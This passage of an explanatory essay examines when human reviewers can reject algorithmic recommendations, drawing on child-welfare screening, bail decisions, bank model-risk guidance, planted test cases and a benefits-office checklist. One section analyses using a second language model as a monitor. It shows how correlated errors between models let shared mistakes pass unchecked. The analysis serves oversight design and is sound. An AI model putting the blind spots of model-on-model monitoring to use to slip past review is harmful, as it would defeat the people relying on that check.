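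*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the program had miscalculated some of its inputs while in use, so some families received scores that were too high or too low. The researchers calculated the scores the program should have shown and compared them with what the screeners saw and decided.

The researchers found that screeners were less likely to follow the program when the displayed score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. If two reports both showed a score of 18, for example, but the second should have shown 10, screeners would be less likely to investigate the second. The program still influenced them, since their decisions changed after the county introduced it.

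The screeners could do this because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records. A fault that garbles those records produces a score that doesn't match the file, and an experienced screener may notice the mismatch without knowing its cause. She would find it harder to notice an error already in the records, because the file and the score would agree. The officer with the $2,800 flag would have the same difficulty if all she has is the quarterly wage return.

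The study compared the displayed score with what a working program would have calculated, not with what later happened to the child. Screeners who ignored a wrong score were closer to the program's intended answer, but that answer could also have been wrong.

Later research in the same county also suggests that departures from the score weren't random. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng and colleagues (2022) estimated that if the county had followed the program alone, the shares of Black and white children whose families were investigated would have differed by 20 percentage points. With the screeners' decisions, they differed by 9 points. The smaller gap doesn't prove that the individual decisions were more accurate, though the screeners told the researchers that they were correcting for things the program didn't account for.

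### Bail judges who did worse than the program

By contrast, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the American bail judges it studied did worse than a program when they departed from its recommendations on whether to release defendants before trial. Most made departures that were no better than random ones. In the earlier formula, *d* and *f* were about equal for those judges, so a rejection gave no information about whether the recommendation was wrong.

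To reach this result, the researchers had to deal with a gap in the data. If a judge releases a defendant, the court later learns whether he missed a hearing or was arrested again. If the judge detains him, nobody finds out what he would have done. The researchers filled the gap by using differences between judges. With invented numbers and a straight line, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so each judge gets a similar mix of defendants.
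2. One judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants, and 10% of those 60 commit misconduct. Another releases 80, and 15% of those 80 do.
3. Extending the trend to a judge who releases all 100 gives a misconduct rate of 20%. So about 20 of every 100 defendants would commit misconduct if they were all released.
4. Of the 80 defendants whom the more lenient judge released, 12 committed misconduct. The other 8 must be among the 20 she detained, which implies a misconduct rate of 40% for them.

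Applying the same reasoning separately to defendants with different risk scores gives an estimate of how much misconduct there would have been if a judge had released the same number of people but let the program choose them. If 12 of the 80 people she released committed misconduct, but only 10 of the program's 80 would have, her departures from the program's recommendations made her decisions worse. The number of releases has to be equal because a judge could otherwise look better by detaining more people.

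The method depends on the last stretch of the trend, where there may be few or no judges. In the example, if misconduct rose faster than the straight line as judges released the riskiest defendants, the rate for all 100 might be 25% instead of 20%. Then 13 of the 20 people whom the lenient judge detained would have committed misconduct, and she would look much better at choosing whom to detain.

The comparison also favours the program in one respect, because researchers score both judges and the program on the outcome the program was built to predict. A judge may have detained a man because he had threatened his wife, but the judge gets little credit for that if a missed hearing counts the same as an assault. Judges' other aims could explain some of their departures from the recommendations, but they are a less convincing explanation for those that look random.

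The Pennsylvania screeners were responding to a program that had malfunctioned, and their files often contradicted it, whereas these judges were trying to improve on a program that worked as designed. Staff may well be good at noticing a malfunction but poor at picking out the unusual cases in which a working program is wrong. If so, urging officers to reject more flags could lead to more mistakes, but forbidding rejection would leave nobody to stop a faulty release of the software.

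The other 10% of judges outperformed the program in both accuracy and fairness when they departed from it. The researchers found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information that the program lacked and reacted less to striking events. At the benefits office, such information could be a payslip the program lacked, and a striking event could be a fraud case in last week's news.

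An institution would need many cases to find out which officers reject well. If a fifth of the flags are wrong, an officer who rejects ten at random has about a 12% chance of being right in four or more of them. Four correct rejections out of ten would therefore not be enough to show that an officer does better than chance, even though that is twice the average for random rejections.

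## What makes a check able to reject a recommendation?

An institution can arrange its officers' work so that they are able to reject recommendations, even if it can't easily tell which officers are good at it. Six conditions seem to matter: written criteria, a burden of proof on the proposer, capable reviewers, equal effort to accept or reject, the power to stop a faulty system, and a fallback. The evidence comes mostly from cases where one condition was missing, since nobody seems to have run an experiment that adds them one at a time.

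### Six conditions

An office should write its rejection criteria before the first flag arrives. After seeing the $2,800 figure, an officer who finds a gap in the record can usually think of a reason why it doesn't matter this time. The official who listed the broken links in Deloitte's report as formatting issues apparently had no rule for what a broken link meant. No list covers every fault, so the criteria must also let an officer reject a flag for a reason nobody foresaw.

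The burden of proof should fall on whoever proposes the action, because that party usually holds the test results and error logs. In the Horizon cases, English courts put the burden on the accused, although the Post Office held the evidence of the software's faults. Under this rule, some correct flags will be rejected because paperwork is missing. The rule needs an exception for software that recommends paying a benefit, because wrongly rejecting that recommendation hurts the claimant.

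Reviewers need all three of competence, time and independence. The American bail judges had the authority to depart from the program, but most of them used it badly. Polish job-centre staff had the authority too, but they lacked time and feared their supervisors. Time is the easiest to check. If reviewing a flag properly takes 20 minutes and an officer has 30 hours a week for flags, she can handle 90 a week. If her manager sends her 150, she has only 12 minutes for each, even if the manual requires more.

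Accepting a recommendation should take as much effort as rejecting it, which is reportedly not the case at the UK Home Office. An office could ask reviewers for one line with each decision, citing the page that proves the debt if they accept a flag or giving the reason it failed if they reject it. If each acceptance took an extra minute, this would add about 17 hours of work per 1,000 accepted flags.

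Somebody also has to be able to stop the system, which the tribunal members in the robodebt cases could not do. But if any officer could switch it off, one officer's mistake could halt everybody's work. A sensible compromise is to name one manager who can suspend the system and require her to look into it after a set number of similar rejections.

The last condition is a fallback procedure. An officer who has no other way to settle a case will be tempted to accept the flag. At the benefits office, the fallback is a letter to the employer, which works only if somebody has time to send it and read the reply.

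### Effective challenge in banks

SR 11-7, American guidance on the models that banks use to approve loans, value assets and measure risk, combines several of these conditions in one idea. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance in 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017 with minor changes.

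The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* calls the idea *effective challenge*. It means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get the model changed. It depends on three things:

- **Incentives:** the people who validate a model don't build or use it and have no stake in the result, and the bank ties their pay to the quality of their reviews.
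- **Competence:** they understand both the mathematics and the business that will use the model.
- **Influence:** they have explicit authority to challenge developers and users and to take their findings higher, and senior management supports them.

Suppose a bank builds a model to predict which small firms will default. A validator tests it on loans from the last recession and finds that it misses most of the defaults. Under SR 11-7, the bank should then forbid the model's use, or permit it only under very tight constraints, until somebody fixes the flaws. If they are too severe to fix, "the model should be rejected". If the bank has too few old loans to run the test, it should tell users and senior managers and add other controls.

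The bank can't leave this work to the loan officers who use the model. The guidance warns that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. A loan officer on commission will complain about a model that rejects good customers, but may say nothing about one that approves bad ones. A benefits agency with a recovery target has a similar bias.

SR 11-7 also proposes judging validators' influence by looking for a pattern of actual cases in which their work led to changes in a model or its use. Finding none isn't conclusive, since the models may all have been good. But a bank that has validated 200 models and changed none should have to explain why.

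Its advice on overrides, where staff ignore or alter a model's output, is more useful than simply measuring the rejection rate. The bank should record why staff overrode the model and track how those cases turned out, so that rejections also help it repair the system. If the overrides consistently improve the results, the bank probably needs a better model.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, SR 26-2. The table compares the old guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

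| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A validator's position | Explicit authority to challenge developers and users and to take findings higher | Enough independence, standing and influence to bring about changes |
| A badly flawed model | No use, or tightly limited use, until repaired; rejection if beyond repair | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "may be warranted"; no line on rejection |
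| Use before validation | If validation isn't feasible, with disclosure and other controls | Also for an urgent business need, with similar precautions |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | As often as the model's use and risks call for |
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their use of models; the FDIC generally exempted its banks under $1 billion | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
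| Force | Guidance, phrased as what banks "should" do | Guidance that says non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism" |
| Generative and agentic AI | Written before today's systems | Excluded |

The new text keeps effective challenge, so a validator can still object and a bank can still reject a model. But she can no longer cite a sentence in which her regulator tells the bank to reject a model it can't repair. Her influence now depends more on the bank's policy, which the executives who want the model may help write. Regulators can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe, but the model may already have caused harm by then.

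There are good arguments for the change. A small bank with three simple models doesn't need to review each one annually, and the staff who write those reviews could be testing something riskier. A bank facing a new kind of fraud may protect more customers with a partly tested model than with none. SR 26-2 also judges validation by its rigour rather than by where validators work in the organisation, which is fair, because a separate department can also approve every model it reviews.

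The exclusions are harder to defend. SR 26-2 leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules that don't rest on a statistical, economic or financial theory. If the benefits office were a bank, the guidance probably wouldn't cover its division of wages by thirteen, and it wouldn't cover a language model that replaced the program either. The agencies left out generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions by themselves, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

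Banks disagree about what this omission means. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers have to sort out the problems of agentic AI alone. Another American Banker opinion piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the technology changes too fast for a fixed framework and that banks still have to govern it. The guidance supports the second reading, since it tells banks to use their existing risk practices to guide controls on anything it doesn't cover.

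The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, promised a joint request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as planned. The FDIC has since published its own request, but that one concerns examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. A search in late November found no published copy of the joint request.

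The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners on generative and agentic AI, which it calls by the Trump administration's term, "Super Intelligence". According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, clicking a button is not enough, and a reviewer must have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate, reject, modify or halt what the system does. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that a high volume of approvals can undermine oversight, and that the framework mentions kill switches and tested fallback procedures.

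The OCC's framework is closer to the six conditions than SR 26-2 is, but it creates no new requirements. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. An examiner can still ask whether reviewers have time to reject anything, and a bank that wants a good examination will prepare an answer. CNA's sources said examiners were already asking about kill switches in June.

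### Planting wrong cases

A bank or a benefits office can meet all six conditions on paper and still not know how many wrong recommendations its reviewers catch. The most direct way to find out is to mix recommendations known to be wrong in with the real ones and count how many the reviewers reject.

Airports have done this for years with *threat image projection*. Software inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener marks the bag, the software identifies the weapon as a test image, and she looks at the bag again without it. If she misses the weapon, the software notifies her. The airport can measure how often screeners detect weapons under normal working conditions, without searching any passenger because of a test image.

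The benefits office could do something similar:

1. It collects closed cases in which weekly wages later proved the flag wrong.
2. It changes the names and dates so that the files look current, and checks that no real person matches them.
3. It slips them into the officers' queue at random, together with disguised cases in which the flag was right.
4. The computer blocks any letter or recovery that an officer orders on a planted file.
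5. It tells the officer afterwards, and counts how many wrong flags she rejected and how many right ones.

The correct cases are necessary because an officer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

Suppose the office plants 30 wrong flags and its officers reject all 30. By the rule of three, the office can be 95% confident only that the officers' miss rate is below about 10%. Officers who missed 10% of wrong flags would still have a 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, chance of catching all 30. If the 30 consisted of ten cases of mistaken identity, ten mid-quarter starts and ten bonuses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate for each type would be about 26%.

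The result also lets the office estimate how many wrong flags officers missed. Suppose officers catch 90% of planted wrong flags, and last year they rejected 45 real flags that turned out to be wrong. If they catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones, about 45/0.9 = 50 wrong flags arrived and officers missed five. But if real errors are harder to spot and the true detection rate is 75%, about 60 arrived and officers missed 15.

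Real errors are probably harder to spot than planted ones, because the office can plant only mistakes that somebody once discovered, and those tend to be the obvious ones. People also tend to miss more when there is rarely anything to find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. If the office plants errors much more often than they occur naturally, it will measure officers who are more alert than usual. It could also use planted errors to keep officers alert, but then it would have to keep planting them.

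### Is it fair to plant false cases?

Planting cases involves deceiving staff, and the usual answer is to tell them in advance that it will happen, but not when. How the office uses the results matters more. If an officer can lose her job over a missed case, she will protect herself by rejecting every doubtful flag, and the test will have changed the behavior it was meant to measure. Thirty cases shared among ten officers also provide almost no information about any one of them, so an office should use the results to judge the check and to train people.

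Planted files also take officers' time away from real claimants. Thirty files at 20 minutes each take ten hours. If a planted file reached the payment system, it could trigger a debt letter to a real person. The office should therefore test the block in step 4 before planting any files.

In some work these risks are too great. A false report to a child-abuse hotline could send an investigator to look for a family that doesn't exist, delaying help for a real child, and a false laboratory result could lead a doctor to treat the wrong patient. Hospitals and hotlines can instead test staff on old cases in a separate session. Staff will be more careful when they know they are being tested, so the measured detection rate will probably be too high, but that is better than endangering people.

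### Claims that a machine can test

Reviewing is much easier when a wrong claim fails a mechanical test. Mathematics is the clearest example. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. OpenAI said the results without such proofs could contain errors.

A Lean proof starts with a formal statement of the theorem and then gives the steps. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. The reviewer doesn't have to trust the model or follow the argument. She still has to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, and that the author hasn't added an unproved assumption, which Lean can list for her. The kernel would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, much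 as the wage-match program correctly divides $5,200 by thirteen.

Without a formal proof, a specialist has to read the manuscript. If each took 40 hours, reading 200 manuscripts would take 8,000 hours, or about four years of one person's work. A model can write such papers much faster than a specialist can read them, so the number of people able to reject a paper limits how many papers mathematicians can accept.

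The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program used on a vast number of devices, reached a limit of this kind. Since 2019 the project had paid people for reporting security flaws, and it had confirmed 87 flaws. Daniel Stenberg, the project's leader, wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that more than 15% of reports used to be genuine, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Many of the invalid reports were plausible text from language models. At 5%, a small team has to read 20 reports, on average, to find one real flaw. The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to send so many.

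Maintainers can also require a working demonstration, such as a short script that makes the program crash or leak data. A maintainer runs it on an isolated computer and closes the report if nothing happens. This puts the burden of proof on the person who sends the report. However, some real flaws are hard to demonstrate, and someone who has found one may give up.

Good reports can cause overload too. By April, Stenberg was describing a flood of often very good reports that took him hours a day. A mechanical test would not have reduced that work much, because genuine reports pass it and somebody still has to fix the flaws they describe.

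Benefit decisions contain a few testable claims. Once the office has weekly wages, a program can check whether each reaches $300. But no program can test whether the woman meant to deceive anyone, so the office shouldn't judge her intent more quickly because the arithmetic is easy to check.

### Can one model screen another?

Where no mechanical test exists, an institution may ask a second language model to review the first one's recommendations. Greenberg Traurig calls this "LLM-as-a-judge" and lists it among the kinds of testing in the OCC's framework. The review is fast and cheap, but its value depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes.

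Suppose 200 of 1,000 flags are wrong. A second model marks 80% of the wrong flags and 10% of the correct ones as doubtful, and officers read only the flags it marks. In the right-hand column, half the wrong flags share a cause that neither model can detect, such as a missing start date, and the second model marks none of those.

| | Separate mistakes | Half the mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags it doubts | 160 | 80 |
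| Correct flags it doubts | 80 | 80 |
| Flags that nobody reads | 760 | 840 |
| Wrong flags among those | 40 | 120 |
| Officers' time saved, at 20 minutes a flag | 253 hours | 280 hours |

The screener that lets through three times as many errors also saves more time, so a manager who looked only at the workload would prefer it.

Research suggests that models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree about a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models used as judges gave higher scores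 to models that resembled them, and that errors became more alike as models improved.

Buying the second model from another company is therefore weak protection, and a better model may agree with the first one's mistakes more often. The evidence comes mostly from exam-style questions, so the exact figures won't apply to a benefits office. An office can measure the overlap by giving both models its planted cases and counting the errors that both miss.

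Giving the second model different evidence, such as the woman's payslips, helps more. An office can also let the second model send flags back but not clear them for recovery, so that its mistakes waste time rather than take a claimant's money. The office then saves only the time officers would have spent on the flags the model sends back, at most 240 in the example.

### What an outside assessor could add

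The staff who plant the cases, choose the screener and report the results may all work for the manager who bought the software, while an outside assessor does not. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a method for such assessors and distinguish *assurance* from an audit. In their terms, an audit usually looks at a system's results after launch and determines what is wrong. Assurance also examines how people design and run the system, can start before launch, and ends in recommendations for improvement.

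The assessor works with four documents:

- a table of who is responsible for what at each stage
- interview questions for everyone involved, from managers to the people affected
- a rubric that grades the system against good practice
- a template for the report

At the benefits office, the interviews might be the most valuable part, because an officer may tell an outside assessor that she never has time to write to employers. No test of the software would reveal that. The assessor could also choose the planted cases and keep the answers secret until the count is finished.

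Kim and colleagues tried the method on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a program that helps a public agency allocate housing support, and they also interviewed six experts. They report that, using the method, they found problems specific to each system, but they applied it themselves and call the evidence early. They don't claim to have shown that a better process causes better results.

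An outside assessor who only gives advice cannot halt anything. The assessor may also lack access to important data, and one who depends on the agency for next year's contract has a reason to soften criticism. An agency that wants the assessor's report to matter could commit in advance to publishing it and to suspending the software if the assessor finds a named fault, such as a detection rate below an agreed level.

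### A one-page intake check for the benefits office

The sheet below applies when an officer is considering a wage-match flag as a reason to recover money.

| | Question | Where the officer looks | Reject the flag if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which release produced it, on what date and from which return? | The provenance record | Any of the three is missing |
| 2 | Does the return belong to this claimant? | The name, social security number and employer on both records | The number differs, or she denies working there and the employer can't confirm it |
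| 3 | What did she earn in each week? | The employer's weekly figures, or payslips | The file has only a quarterly total or an average |
| 4 | Did she earn $300 or more in each week she claimed? | The weekly wages and the rule in force at the time | She earned less (reject it for that week only) |
| 5 | Has the office tested this release on people who work as she does? | The manager's test record | The release is untested, or her pattern of work is outside the tests |
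| 6 | Has she had a chance to answer? | The office's letter and her reply | Nobody sent a letter, or nobody has read the reply |
| 7 | Does the file support every statement in the draft? | The pages that the draft cites | A statement that the debt depends on has no support, or the draft alleges fraud |
| 8 | Did anybody edit the flag? | The edit history | An edit has no name or reason |
| 9 | Is there any other reason to doubt it? | The whole file | The officer can state one that nobody has resolved |

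The back of the sheet says what happens next:

- **To accept,** the officer writes down the page that shows the weekly wages. To reject, she writes the number of the question and a short reason.
- **After a rejection,** the office asks the employer for weekly earnings. It recovers nothing while it waits, and it decides the case on the reply, without the flag.
- **If one release fails the same question three times in a month,** a named manager suspends its use for recovery until she has found the cause.
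- **Every month,** the office adds a few planted cases, some wrong and some right, and publishes the running totals.

Question 5 will sometimes reject a correct flag, but this does little harm if the weekly wages are already in the file, because those wages are enough to establish the debt without the program.

The $2,800 flag fails question 3. Every other flag from this program would also fail if it reached an officer before the employer had supplied weekly wages, because the program never has that data. The manager would probably have to suspend the program within the first month, and the office could then use the matches only to decide which employers to write to.
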